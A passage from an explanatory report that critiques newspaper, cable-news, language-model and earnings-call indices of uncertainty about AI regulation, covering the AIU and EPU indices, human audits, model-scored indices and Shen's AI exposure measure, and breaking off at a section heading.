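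The article counts are also small. The published analysis covers 112 months, from January 2016 to April 2025. Even if all 34,187 articles came from those months, they would average only about 15 per outlet per month before the keyword filter, and far fewer in the quiet years used as the base. Reyes explains on the data page, *AI Uncertainty (AIU) Index*, that a value of 0.0 means no article passed all three lists that month.

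The Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), a research centre at King's College London, published the paper in February 2026 and hosts an online dashboard, the *AI Uncertainty Index*. The data page marks some values as preliminary and lists January 2026 as the date Reyes retrieved the articles. Reyes's August policy brief, *Uncertainty* (2026), revised the economic estimates but covered the same months, up to April 2025. Both analyses therefore stop before the US Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws and before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The retrieved articles also predate the Omnibus's publication in July.

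### Product launches, job fears and rules

The AIU index has no list of policy terms, so an article about AI, jobs and volatility counts whether or not it mentions a law. Reyes attributes most of the index's movement to technology, changes within industries and the labour market, and does not present it as a measure of regulatory uncertainty. But because it is the best-known uncertainty index for AI, people may well use it as one.

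Reyes read the articles behind the largest movements in the index and highlighted three peaks: the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Two of these events were product launches. The October 2023 articles are the best evidence that the index responds to rules, since they raised doubts about the order's scope and enforcement and about the risk of fragmented regulation.

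The dates line up less closely than they appear to on the chart. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so only two days of that month's coverage could report the signing. Earlier articles may have anticipated the order or the international AI summit that Britain held at the start of November. November's coverage could include the order, the summit, and OpenAI's removal and reinstatement of its chief executive within a week.

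The chart also shows a three-month moving average, which blurs the timing. Reyes's statistical model is a better guide because it predicts each month's index from earlier months and so shows which values were unexpected. The two largest surprises were in January 2025 and May 2023, each more than 4.5 standard deviations above the prediction. October 2023 was 2.4 standard deviations above it. March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, is not among the seven months that differed from the prediction by more than two standard deviations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the US Senate in May 2023, so that month's surprise may have had more to do with regulation than the peak Reyes highlights.

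The index has no list of policy terms, so it can't show how much of its jump in January 2025 came from regulation. That month, DeepSeek released its model and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the most important change in American AI policy that winter. Reyes links the jump to DeepSeek, and the articles do discuss cheaper models, falling share prices and lost jobs. But they also discuss export controls and how hard it would be to regulate such fast adoption.

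The keyword lists can also match irrelevant articles. "Amazon", "apple" and "meta" are in the AI list, and "output" in the economy list also matches a chatbot's output. The software converts all text to lower case, so "job-" matches Steve Jobs. An article on a new Apple phone could match all three lists by mentioning Steve Jobs and a privacy risk.

Factiva's subject codes reduce this problem. An ordinary article on iPhone sales is left out of the sample because Factiva does not file it under AI. Among articles that are filed under AI, the company names change little, since these articles usually contain "artificial intelligence" anyway. The names matter most for articles filed under automation, where a report on warehouse robots at Amazon could count even if it has nothing to do with AI.

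The subject codes don't help with the uncertainty list, in which "risk-" is the weakest term. The EU AI Act itself uses the word often, as in "high-risk" systems and the "systemic risk" on which some duties for large models depend. Most articles explaining the Act will therefore match the list, including those that report that a rule is now settled. Even clear guidelines from the Commission on high-risk systems could raise the index.

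Reyes provides the strongest evidence against reading the AIU index as a measure of uncertainty. An appendix describes a second index, built the same way but without the uncertainty list, so it counts all articles on AI and the economy. This second index accounts for 99% of the monthly variation in the AIU index. If a fairly constant share of these articles contains a word like "risk", removing the rest lowers the counts without changing the shape of the curve, and setting the base to 100 then makes the two series almost identical. On this evidence, the AIU index mostly measures how much the press writes about AI and the economy, although ESCoE describes it as a measure of uncertainty about AI's economic effects rather than of broader discussion of technology or productivity.

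For the economic estimates, Reyes uses only the part of the index that the second index does not explain. The August brief keeps that remainder only in months with a separately dated AI event, such as a model release or a regulatory action. These are sensible adjustments, but the published index still contains the overlap, and the events still include product launches. Reyes also cautions that less coverage does not necessarily mean that uncertainty has been resolved. The index may fall only when journalists turn to other topics, whether or not the rules have become clearer.

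Nobody has yet reported how often the articles that pass the filter express uncertainty about AI. Reyes reviewed 120 randomly chosen articles by hand, but only to check that the software had correctly found where each article began and ended and recorded details such as the date. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, had readers judge the meaning of 12,009 articles.

### Earlier indices of regulation

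Researchers have already built indices for regulation in general and for one fast-moving technology, and their methods could be adapted to AI.

The simplest way to build an index for one subject is to add a fourth list of terms. Baker and colleagues publish 11 such category indices, for subjects such as health care, national security and regulation. An article counts toward a category if it contains a term from each of the three original lists and one from the category's list. The regulation list has 73 terms, as Xie notes, many about finance and others about subjects such as the minimum wage. An AI index would need a list of terms such as "AI Act" and "algorithmic discrimination".

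An index of uncertainty about AI regulation built from the ten leading papers would have few articles to count. About 0.5% of articles in those papers mention both the economy and uncertainty, a little under half of these also mention policy, and about 17% of those concern regulation. That is roughly 4 articles in 10,000, or two a month in a paper that prints 5,000 articles a month. Baker and colleagues therefore use Newsbank's 1,500 papers for their category indices. AI rules would account for a small part of the regulation articles, so an AI index would need a similarly large archive or the trade press.

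Sinclair and Xie (2021), in *Sentiment and Uncertainty about Regulation*, measure how uncertain the language about regulation is, rather than counting articles. They began with 822,737 articles from seven American newspapers that contained a word starting with "regulat" or "deregulat". Many of these had nothing to do with government, such as a sports column wishing for more regulations in the NFL. To filter these out, Sinclair and Xie collected phrases from the titles of federal rules published or planned between 1995 and 2019. For example, they took "test procedure", "trace metal" and "clean water act" from the title "Test Procedures for the Analysis of Trace Metals Under the Clean Water Act".

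A passage counts as regulatory if one of these phrases appears in the same sentence as the "regulat" word or in the sentence before or after it. After two people had removed vague phrases such as "first quarter", 10,645 phrases and 493,418 articles remained. An article's uncertainty score is the percentage of words in its regulatory passages that are on a list of 297 uncertainty words, such as "doubt", "vague" and "confusion". Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald developed the list from American companies' annual reports. About half the articles scored above zero.

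A regression then turns the scores into a monthly index:

score of an article = effect of the month + effect of the newspaper + remainder

The month effects make up the index. The newspaper effects remove lasting differences in style between papers, so the index doesn't rise just because a gloomier paper published more articles that month. The method also largely removes the effect of press attention. If newspapers publish five times as many articles about a rule in the same tone, an EPU-style count rises fivefold, while this index stays the same.

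An AI index would need a different source for its phrase list, because few federal rules have dealt with AI. The titles of state bills and the headings of the EU AI Act would be a reasonable substitute. The uncertainty words would also need checking, since journalists may prefer phrases such as "legal limbo" that companies avoid in annual reports.

Cryptocurrency, like AI, grew quickly before governments decided how to regulate it. Ni, Härdle and Xie (2021), in *A Machine Learning Based Regulatory Risk Index for Cryptocurrencies*, collected articles from the main online cryptocurrency news sites. (This is Taojun Xie, not the Zhoudan Xie who worked with Sinclair.) To find the articles about policy without labelling thousands by hand, they used a topic model, which treats each article as a mixture of topics inferred from words that tend to occur together. They then measured how far each article's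 mixture was from that of articles known to concern policy.

The Hellinger distance measures how much the topic mixtures of two articles differ, from 0 for identical mixtures to 1 for mixtures with nothing in common. For two articles with topic shares *p* and *q*, it is the square root of half the sum of (√*p* − √*q*)² over all topics. For example, if a known policy article is 80% regulation and 20% prices, an article that is 70% regulation and 30% prices has a distance of 0.08 from it, while one that is 10% regulation and 90% prices has a distance of 0.54. Only the first of these two would count as policy news.

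The index measures how often policy news appears, without checking whether that news expresses uncertainty. A report that China has banned an activity outright would raise the index, although a ban leaves little uncertainty. The method for finding articles would work well for AI, where the vocabulary changes every few months, but it would have to be combined with a way of detecting uncertainty.

Language models can also be used to build newspaper indices. *RAUI*, by Ghomi and Hurtado at Spain's central bank, describes a method for building an uncertainty indicator on any topic the user defines. Software finds newspaper articles whose meaning is close to the topic, instead of matching words, and a language model then processes them. For *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) used a small OpenAI model to rate the intensity of geopolitical risk in about 5 million articles from 1960 to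 2025. A model given a precise question, such as whether an article expresses doubt about when the duties for high-risk AI systems will apply, could in principle avoid counting the "risk" in "high-risk" as a sign of uncertainty.

### An AI policy index from cable news

No newspaper index of uncertainty about AI rules alone seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a television index by Romih, Dajčman and Baruca, presented in *Na kabelskih novicah temelječ indeks negotovosti umetnointeligenčne politike* ("A cable-news-based index of AI policy uncertainty"). They used a Stanford University tool that searches the captions of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, with data from January 2022 to May 2024.

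The index is the number of seconds of screen time in which the captions contain a term from each of three lists within a 60-second window. The lists cover AI, policy and uncertainty, but not the economy. The AI list has seven terms, including "AI", "chatbot" and "OpenAI". The policy list includes "Congress", "legislation", "regulation", "data protection", "intellectual property", "security" and "White House". The uncertainty list consists of "uncertain", "risk", "stress" and their variants.

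Both this index and a version without the policy list peaked in May 2023, when, according to Romih and colleagues, politicians and the media were warning of AI's dangers and calling for regulation.

| Captions in May 2023 | Seconds |
|---|---|
| AI | 66,981 |
| AI and uncertainty | 6,925 |
| AI, uncertainty and policy | 1,895 |

Only 27% of the screen time on AI uncertainty remained after filtering with the policy list, even in a month when calls for regulation were in the news. An index without such a list, like Reyes's, may therefore consist mostly of coverage unrelated to rules. The comparison is loose, because a policy word is more likely to appear in a whole newspaper article than in one minute of television.

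The 60-second window improves on matching whole articles, since words spoken within a minute of each other are more likely to be about the same thing. The word lists are weaker, because "security" matches any discussion of cyberattacks and "stress" matches a senator who stresses that the rules are clear. Romih and colleagues report that AI had only 24.3% more screen time in May 2023 than in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Either that figure is wrong or the AI list matched a lot of material that wasn't about AI. They acknowledge that the index relies too heavily on the United States, on cable channels and on the chosen words.

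### How to build an index of AI rules

A better index would combine parts of these methods. The AI list should contain technical terms and no company names. The rules list should name particular laws, such as the AI Act and California's SB 53, and include general terms such as "AI bill", because journalists write about possible laws before they have names. The uncertainty list should leave out "risk" and include phrases such as "unclear", "awaiting guidance" and "legal challenge". Terms from all three lists should appear within a few sentences of each other. The sources should include the legal and trade press, and European newspapers in their own languages.

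A newspaper index can measure either attention to regulation or doubt about it, depending on its denominator. In this invented example, a government publishes a long-awaited law in the second month.

| | Month before | Month of publication |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Articles about AI rules | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, articles that express doubt about the rules | 8 | 25 |
| Doubt, as a share of all articles | 0.08% | 0.25% |
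| Doubt, as a share of articles about AI rules | 40% | 25% |

The measure triples just as the law becomes clearer if it is divided by all articles, as in the EPU index, but falls by more than a third if it is divided by articles about AI rules. The second version is closer to measuring uncertainty, but it is noisy when there are few articles. If 8 of 20 articles about AI rules mention uncertainty, chance alone could move that 40% share by about 21 points either way, so the index would need several hundred such articles a month to be of much use. Publishing both versions would show readers whether a jump reflects more coverage of AI rules or more uncertainty about them.

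Separate series for the United States and the EU would also help, since a Commission proposal can unsettle European firms in a month when nothing happens in Washington. The AIU index averages American, British and European outlets into one number. With enough articles, a language model or a team of readers could also sort the doubts by whether they concern the content, timing, interpretation or enforcement of rules.

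## Checking newspaper indices against human readers and language models

An article can contain the words an index searches for and still express no doubt about policy. To find out how often that happens, researchers have people read and classify a sample of articles, then compare the results with the software's classifications. The readers need a coding guide that defines policy uncertainty and explains how to classify hard cases, and they need practice using it. Several readers should classify some of the same articles. If trained readers can't agree, the guide or the articles are vague, and researchers have no firm standard for judging the software.

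A false positive is an article that the software flags but the readers reject, and a false negative is one that the readers accept but the software misses. In an invented example, readers and a keyword filter judge the same 1,000 articles about AI rules.

| | Readers see doubt | Readers see none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the article | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Filter does not flag it | 110 | 740 | 850 |
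| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged articles that the readers accept, here 90 out of 150, or 60%. Recall is the share of articles accepted by the readers that the filter flags, here 90 out of 200, or 45%. The filter agrees with the readers on 83% of all articles, but a filter that flagged nothing would agree on 80%.

An index can still show whether doubt is rising or falling despite such mistakes if the error rates stay steady. If the number of articles expressing doubt doubled to 400, this filter would flag 225 instead of 150, so the index would rise, but by too little. Error rates are less likely to stay steady when the vocabulary of the news changes, for example when new guidelines lead newspapers to use the phrase "high-risk" more often.

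Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to read the articles the filter rejected, and very few of them will contain anything relevant.

### The audit behind the EPU index

Baker and colleagues spent six months designing their check on the EPU index and another 18 months running it. After a pilot with 2,000 articles, they had a 65-page guide. The student readers each practised on at least 100 articles and met the researchers every week. The students then read 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012 in random order, so that their growing experience would not be mistaken for a change over time.

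The readers had to decide whether an article was about policy-related economic uncertainty, even to a limited extent. The article had to link the uncertainty to policy, so economic doubts in one paragraph and a mention of Congress in another were not enough. An article about unpredictable tax revenue counted if it attributed the unpredictability at least partly to policy choices, but not if it attributed it only to the economy.

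The researchers used the audit mainly to choose the six policy words, the combination with the lowest sum of the false positive and false negative rates. They left out "tax" because it would have caught too many articles that were not about policy, such as a 1991 *New York Times* report on Treasury prices that mentioned tax-exempt securities. It would also have caught many relevant articles that the six words miss, but requiring "government" and "tax" together was no real improvement. They used the same procedure to choose the longer list of policy words for the index that starts in 1900.

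Baker and colleagues then built one series from the readers' judgments and another from the keywords. The quarterly versions had a correlation of 0.86 from 1985 to 2012, and the yearly versions had a correlation of 0.93 from 1900 to 2010. The difference between the quarterly versions was almost unrelated to economic growth, so the keywords' errors don't seem to follow the business cycle.

Part of this agreement comes from the method, however. The readers saw only articles that mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, because almost all the others would have been irrelevant. The researchers multiplied both series by the share of all articles that mentioned both. If that share doubles and nothing else changes, both series double, even if the keywords and the readers often disagree about which articles discuss policy.

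The audit therefore tested the policy words but not the uncertainty words. The human readers never saw an article reporting that it "remains unclear" whether Congress will act unless it also contained "uncertain" or "uncertainty". This is a serious gap for an index of uncertainty about AI rules, because the uncertainty words distinguish articles that express doubt about the rules from those that only discuss them.

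Of the articles that the audit's readers accepted, 68% discussed uncertainty about what policy would be or when it would come, 47% about its economic effects, and 10% about who would decide it. Only 5% were mainly about uncertainty falling, which supports Reyes's warning that an index may fall just because journalists turn to other topics.

### How far the readers disagreed

Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) re-examined the audit's labels in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty*. Only 16% of the articles had labels from more than one reader, fewer than the quarter that Baker and colleagues describe. On those articles, pairs of readers agreed 80% of the time. Readers said yes to about 43% of them, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60. Keith and colleagues call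 that moderate.

Keith and colleagues had ten analysts and PhD students relabel 37 of the articles to see whether the articles themselves were ambiguous. The new labels matched the old ones 70% of the time where the original readers had agreed, and 50% where they had been split. The researchers take the difference as preliminary evidence of real ambiguity. But most of the split articles had one yes and one no, and any new label matches half of such a pair, so a match rate near 50% was almost guaranteed.

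The 70% figure is more informative, but not very reassuring. Even where the original readers were unanimous, new readers matched them only about 11 percentage points more often than chance. The new readers had much shorter instructions, which may partly explain the low agreement. Some articles are also hard to classify. One reader had to infer that a policy was uncertain from the existence of an opinion piece about it.

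Keith and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, which learns from the labels how strongly each word points to policy uncertainty. They tested it on 687 later articles not used in training.

| Test on 687 articles, 2007–2012 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPU keywords | 61% | 69% | 70% |
| Trained classifier | 69% | 72% | 76% |

The classifier did only slightly better on individual articles, but the choice of method had a large effect on the index. When Keith and colleagues applied both methods to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, the two series had a correlation of only 0.38. They find this worrying for the validity of the EPU index.

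The classifier's results are at least as worrying. Keith and colleagues used it to estimate that around 20% or 40% of *Times* articles were about policy uncertainty, depending on how they added up its results. Even the lower estimate is about forty times the share of articles in the ten EPU papers that mention both the economy and uncertainty, which is 0.5%. The classifier was trained on a sample in which readers had accepted about two articles in five, and Keith and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased it.

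As an outside check, the paper compares both series with the VIX, a measure of expected stock-market volatility. It reports a correlation of 0.26 for the classifier and 0.15 for the keywords, but one of its tables gives 0.37 for the keywords, which would reverse the ranking. The experiment shows that the index depends heavily on the method, but not which method is better.

### Language models as readers

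Researchers can use a language model to apply the readers' question to every article instead of a sample. *Narratives to Numbers* (Hartley, 2025) trained openly available models on the labels from the EPU audit. For their geopolitical risk index, Iacoviello and Tong instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a written definition and a scale from 0 to 1. In *Quantifying Deregulation and its Economic Effects* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello used the same model to score how far articles discuss cutting regulation, and distinguished between calls for a cut, formal proposals and enacted measures.

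| | Hartley | Iacoviello and Tong | Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Does the article discuss policy uncertainty? | How intense is the geopolitical risk? | How strongly does the article concern deregulation? |
| Corpus | 10,393 audited articles, then about 360 million from 1800–1964 | 4.6 million articles from three US papers, 1960–2025 | About 611,000 *New York Times* articles, 1960–2025 |
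| Human check | 1,040 audited articles kept out of training | 1,050 articles | 455 articles, seven readers |
| Agreement with people | Best model finds 82% of articles the readers accepted | Correlation of 0.81 | Correlation of 0.69 |
| Keywords, for comparison | Find 45% | 21% of flagged articles wrong, against 13% for the model | Compared by example only |

Hartley's result is the most relevant to uncertainty about AI rules because its task is the most similar. The keywords misclassified about 40% of articles, whether or not the original reader had felt sure of the answer. Longformer, one of the trained models, misclassified 37% of the articles where readers had marked their answer as uncertain, but only 18% of those where they were certain.

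The models' monthly indices were also closer to the human readers' index than the keyword index was. For 2006 to 2012, which Hartley kept out of training, the keyword index had a correlation of 0.24 with the readers' index, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 for the models. The 0.24 is far below the 0.86 that Baker and colleagues reported, but theirs was a quarterly figure over 28 years. Hartley's test period has only 818 articles, or about ten a month, so a few misjudged articles can change a month's value a lot.

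Geopolitical risk seems to be easier to recognise. Iacoviello and Tong scored the 1,050 articles themselves and agreed with the model on whether there was any risk in 91.6% of them. Their breakdown implies precision and recall of about 86% each. The 21% error rate for keywords comes from an earlier study of ten newspapers over a shorter period, so the comparison is only rough.

In the deregulation study, the language model, unlike a keyword count, can tell the direction of a change. A keyword count rises by one whether a senator wants looser airline rules or a consumer group wants tighter ones. The model's scores have a correlation of 0.69 with the readers' average score, close to the 0.72 between the readers themselves. This comparison slightly favors the model, since an average of several readers is less erratic than any one reader and should be easier to match. GPT-5, a larger and later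 model, reached only 0.72. Better models may therefore add little, because the readers' own disagreement limits how high the correlation can go.

Both GPT-4o-mini projects searched for keywords first to save money, so they missed relevant articles that lacked the keywords. Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello ran the model on 2,000 articles that their search had rejected, and 0.4% discussed deregulation, compared with 5.4% of those it had found. The search had rejected about three times as many articles as it found, so these rates imply that it missed nearly a fifth of all the articles on deregulation. That estimate rests on about eight articles, and the true share could easily be 10% or 30%. The same check on the geopolitical search suggests that it missed only about 3%.

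### Agreement with readers is not the whole test

A model that produces probabilities also needs a probability threshold above which an article counts. Hartley tried four ways of turning probabilities into an index. They gave similar results on the audited articles but differed markedly on 28.4 million newspaper articles from 1850 to 1870.

The threshold also changes which topics an index covers. As Hartley raised it from 0.40 to 0.90 for articles with a negative tone, military terms became 59% rarer and terms for foreign nations 70% rarer. An AI index with a strict threshold might similarly lose articles on chip export controls, where AI rules overlap with foreign policy. Whether it should keep them depends on the purpose of the index and can't be decided from an accuracy score.

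The choice of index can also change economic conclusions. From 1900 to 1950, stock returns fell in months when the keyword index of policy uncertainty rose. This link disappears with Hartley's indices, but reappears when they include only negative articles and use a low threshold. Iacoviello and Tong instead found a stronger link with their index than with a keyword index from the same newspapers. A typical rise in their index went with a 0.13% fall in weekly returns, compared with 0.09% for the keyword index, which they attribute to less noise in the scores. A stronger link with the stock market is therefore weak evidence that an index measures what it is meant to.

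### Model versions, hindsight and reproducibility

A new model version can change an index even when the news has not changed. On the same 1,050 articles, GPT-4o found some geopolitical risk in 26% and GPT-5 in 33%, so switching an index from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would raise it by about a quarter. Correlations between models were 0.86 to 0.94 for geopolitical risk but 0.54 to 0.81 for deregulation. Uncertainty about AI rules is probably at least as hard to measure as deregulation, so correlations as high as those for geopolitical risk seem unlikely.

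The wording of the instructions matters too. Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello tuned their wording to GPT-4o-mini, and they cite research showing that wording that helps one model can make another perform worse. This tuning may explain some of the disagreement between their models. Researchers could run several reasonable wordings and publish the range of results.

Hindsight is harder to detect. A language model's training data may include how a story ended, which could affect how it scores an article written before then. For example, a newspaper might have reported in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the Digital Omnibus would pass before August. A model trained on text from after July could score the article's uncertainty too low.

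Iacoviello and Tong told the model to judge only what each article states or strongly implies, but they didn't test whether knowledge of later events affected its scores. Their own scores and the model's agreed about equally well in every decade, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.85. This agreement is weak evidence against hindsight bias, because they also knew how events such as the Cuban missile crisis ended.

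Researchers could test for hindsight by removing names and dates from the articles and checking whether the scores change, or by scoring the articles with an older model whose training data end before the articles begin. Hindsight could also create a false break in an index that researchers update every month, because the model's training data would include the outcomes of older stories but not of the newest ones.

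Reproducibility is good in the short run. When Iacoviello and Tong ran GPT-4o-mini repeatedly on the same articles, at least 98% of the scores were identical each time. In the long run, reproducibility depends on OpenAI, because nobody else can run the model once the company withdraws it. Hartley's trained models are public, so others can keep using them. Rescoring the whole geopolitical corpus with a new model would cost only about $450. A careful publisher would run the old and new models on the full series and plot the results together before switching.

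### Coding the stage of a rule

Much of the news about AI rules concerns proposals, some of which will never become law. An index that counts all articles about AI rules equally cannot distinguish a month of argument over a bill from a month of explaining a new statute. It would help to separate advocacy, proposals and enacted measures, as the deregulation study does.

In that study, coverage of proposed measures, including advocacy, preceded coverage of enacted ones by two months according to the text and 40 days according to a chart. One would expect this order if the model recognises the stages correctly.

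The scoring would need to change to measure uncertainty, though. Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello score business leaders' calls for deregulation at 0.6, federal proposals at 0.8 and enacted federal laws at 1.0, because they want to measure the strength of deregulation. Passing a law often reduces uncertainty, so separate labels should record the policy's stage, whether the article expresses doubt, and what the doubt is about.

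| What the article reports | Stage | Likely doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A trade association asks for a delay to the AI Act | Advocacy | Little, until officials respond |
| The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | Proposal | Timing |
| The Official Journal publishes the Omnibus | Enacted | Interpretation |
| The guidelines on high-risk systems are still a draft | After enactment | Interpretation |
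| President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Enacted | Which state laws will survive |

The last row shows why "enacted" should not be treated as "settled". The deregulation study's three stages end with enactment, so a fourth stage for guidance, enforcement and court challenges would be useful.

Stage labels would partly make up for the shortage of articles about falling uncertainty. A report that the Omnibus is now law may not mention that companies can plan, but its label would show when doubt about timing should fade. If the labels work, doubts about timing should become rare after July 2026, while doubts about interpretation continue. Human readers would still have to check a sample from each stage, because a model that is good at recognising new laws may be much worse at telling a serious proposal from a lobbyist's wish.

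## Earnings calls and annual reports

Newspaper indices depend on what journalists choose to cover. Listed companies discuss their own prospects on a fixed schedule, in earnings calls and annual reports, so researchers can follow what the same company says about regulation for years.

Most companies listed in the United States hold an earnings call every quarter, soon after publishing their results. Executives discuss the results and the outlook, then answer questions, mostly from financial analysts. The calls became more common after 2000, when the US securities regulator stopped companies from explaining their results privately to selected analysts and journalists, as Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2025) recount in *Text as Data in Economic Analysis*. A typical call lasts about 46 minutes, including 28 minutes of questions and answers, and transcripts are available almost immediately.

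### Political word pairs near words for risk

Most work in this area builds on Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019), *Firm-Level Political Risk*, which scores 178,173 calls by 7,357 companies between 2002 and 2016. The score is the share of a call that deals with political risk:

PRisk = Σ [ 1(*b* is political) × 1(*b* is fewer than 10 words from a risk word) × *w* ] ÷ *B*

Here *b* is a pair of adjacent words in the call, such as "the states", and *B* is the number of pairs in the call. Each 1(…) equals one if its condition holds and zero if not. The weight *w* is the pair's share of all word pairs in a library of political texts, so typical political phrases count for more.

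To find the political pairs, the researchers took every two adjacent words in a textbook on American politics and in newspaper reports on domestic politics. They then removed pairs that also occur in an accounting textbook, business news or recordings of ordinary American speech. About 189,000 pairs remained, including "the constitution", "public opinion" and "the FAA", the American aviation regulator. The risk words are dictionary synonyms of "risk" and "uncertainty", excluding "question", which comes up in every call for other reasons.

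Suppose a call has 7,500 word pairs and only three are political. The remarks and weights are invented.

| Remark | Political pair | Weight | Risk word nearby? | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is uncertain what the states will do about AI" | the states | 0.0002 | Yes | 0.0002 |
| "There is a risk that public opinion turns against chatbots" | public opinion | 0.0001 | Yes | 0.0001 |
| "We met the FAA in March" | the FAA | 0.0003 | No | 0 |

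The sum is 0.0003, and dividing it by 7,500 gives 0.00000004. This number means little by itself, so the researchers divide it by the standard deviation across all calls. If the standard deviation is 0.00000002, the call scores 2. A call half as long with the same remarks would score 4.

That sensitivity to length explains the one clear mistake among the 20 highest-scoring calls. Piedmont Natural Gas held a very short call, and a single irrelevant passage put it near the top. The other 19 calls discussed political risks extensively, such as a ballot on betting limits that worried a casino company.

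Averaged over all companies, the score closely follows the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, as in Xie's comparison. But changes that affect all companies at once explain less than 1% of the variation in the score, and changes that affect whole sectors explain 7.5%. The remaining 92% is specific to individual companies. Hassan and colleagues accept that part of this is measurement error, but they also find that companies that talk more about the risks of a political topic are more likely to lobby on it in the next quarter. If AI rules work the same way, a national index will miss most of the differences between a company whose product falls under a new state law and a competitor whose product does not.

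The researchers also tried to separate political uncertainty from whether the political news was good or bad. They built a second score that counts political word pairs near positive and negative words. Controlling for this score did not change the links between political risk and what companies did, so the risk score seems to measure more than pessimism.

For AI rules, the main problem is outdated vocabulary. The textbook dates from 2013 and the newspaper articles run only to 2016, so the list cannot contain "AI Act", which the Commission proposed in 2021. A discussion of the Act adds to the score only if the speakers also use older political phrases. Because "risk" counts as a risk word, an executive who calmly explains the Act's "high-risk" category can also raise the score. The same problem affects the newspaper indices.

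### Shen's measure of AI talk

Shen built a vocabulary for AI in a similar way, from the titles of 159,444 academic papers on the subject published between 2010 and 2024. It consists of the 50 single words and 50 word pairs from those titles that ranked highest on a standard score for how characteristic a term is. A company's AI exposure is the share of all words and word pairs in its call that are in the vocabulary.

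Many of the terms are good choices, such as "neural network" and "deep learning". Others are ordinary business language, such as "time", "new", "process", "system", "management", "real time" and "short term". The terms also include "breast cancer".

These words seem to dominate the score. The average is 4.4 AI terms per 1,000 words and pairs. A call of 7,500 words has about 15,000 words and pairs, so the average call would contain about 66 AI terms, and nine calls in ten would contain at least 38. Yet the sample starts in 2009, when few companies talked about AI. FactSet, a financial data company, counts how many companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, say "AI" on their calls. Its ten-year average is only 86 calls a quarter (Estrada, 2025, *Earnings calls citing ‘AI’ surge in 2025 as ‘uncertainty’ mentions fade*). Shen's ranking of industries looks odd for the same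 reason. Educational services come first, probably because people there often say "learning", and restaurants and bars rank slightly above communications companies.

Shen measures talk about AI regulation by counting AI terms only in sentences that also contain a word pair about regulation, and scores opportunity and risk the same way. The lists of topic words come from a study of companies' exposure to climate change, and Shen extended them with ChatGPT.

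| AI terms per 1,000 | Average | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI talk | 4.40 | 4.11 | 5.27 | 6.60 | 24.83 |
| With opportunity | 2.44 | 2.41 | 4.44 | 5.91 | 24.83 |
| With risk | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 4.14 | 22.42 |
| With regulation | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 3.99 | 24.83 |

The scores, which put over half of AI talk under opportunity and 18% under regulation, do not look like the product of a sentence rule. One sentence with two AI terms would give a call a regulation score of about 0.13, so small scores should be common. Instead, the score jumps from zero at the 75th percentile to 3.99 at the 90th, which is close to the average call's score for all AI talk. The highest regulation score also equals the highest score for all AI talk, so every AI term in that call would have to share a sentence with a phrase about regulation.

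The most likely explanation is that the software treated whole calls, or very long passages, as single sentences, perhaps because an earlier step had removed the full stops. If so, the 0.78 means that about 18% of calls contain a phrase about regulation somewhere. It does not show how much of the discussion of AI concerns regulation.

Even a correct sentence rule would measure exposure to AI regulation, not uncertainty about it, because it does not require a word expressing doubt. For example, Shen cites a 2024 call in which Universal Music Group praised a Tennessee law against AI voice cloning and said it expected more such laws.

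### Executive Order 14110 and the return premium

Shen also tested how share prices reacted to President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023. Shen sorted companies into five equal groups by AI exposure and compared the groups' returns over the next ten trading days, adjusted for market-wide movements.

| Group by AI exposure | Return over ten days |
|---|---|
| Lowest | −2.22% |
| Second | −3.31% |
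| Middle | −2.59% |
| Fourth | −3.63% |
| Highest | −4.06% |

The most exposed companies did 1.84 percentage points worse than the least exposed, a statistically significant gap. Shen takes this as evidence that the order hurt companies that depend on AI.

There are several reasons to doubt that the fall in share prices reflects uncertainty about regulation. The companies were grouped by their score for all AI talk, which includes many ordinary words, rather than by their regulation score. Companies with high scores are also smaller, younger and less profitable than the others and hold more cash, so their shares could fall together for reasons unrelated to AI. The order's main reporting duty applied only to developers of the most powerful models, and most companies in the top group are not among them. A fall in price mainly shows that investors expected lower or riskier profits, which a clear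 but costly rule would also cause.

Shen argues that if AI regulation makes some companies riskier, their shares should earn more on average over the long run, because investors usually want a higher return for holding riskier shares. When companies are weighted by market value, the tenth with the highest AI exposure earned 0.96 percentage points a month more than the tenth with the lowest. When all companies are weighted equally, the most exposed tenth earned 0.32 points less, a difference that could be due to chance. Shen concludes that regulatory uncertainty matters most for large companies with mature AI businesses, while opportunity matters most for small companies that are just starting.

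The regulation score could have provided a direct test of this, but it was zero for at least three quarters of the observations, too many to sort companies into groups by score. Shen did use the score in regressions. When every company counts equally, a higher score goes with significantly lower returns, the opposite of what was expected. When companies are weighted by size, the relationship is also negative over the whole period, but almost exactly zero for 2016 to 2023.

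The regulatory explanation therefore rests on company size. Shen assumes that large companies worry about regulation, and interprets their higher returns as compensation for that worry. A simpler explanation is that large technology companies did much better between 2009 and 2023 than investors had expected. As further evidence for the role of size, Shen reports that the gap after Biden's order shrinks from 1.84 to 1.11 points when the largest fifth of companies is excluded. But that change is about as large as the standard error of either estimate, so it could easily be chance. Shen also found no significantly positive premium with a method designed to correct for risks that the other tests leave out, and suggests that 168 months of data may be too few for that method.

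### A language model reads the calls

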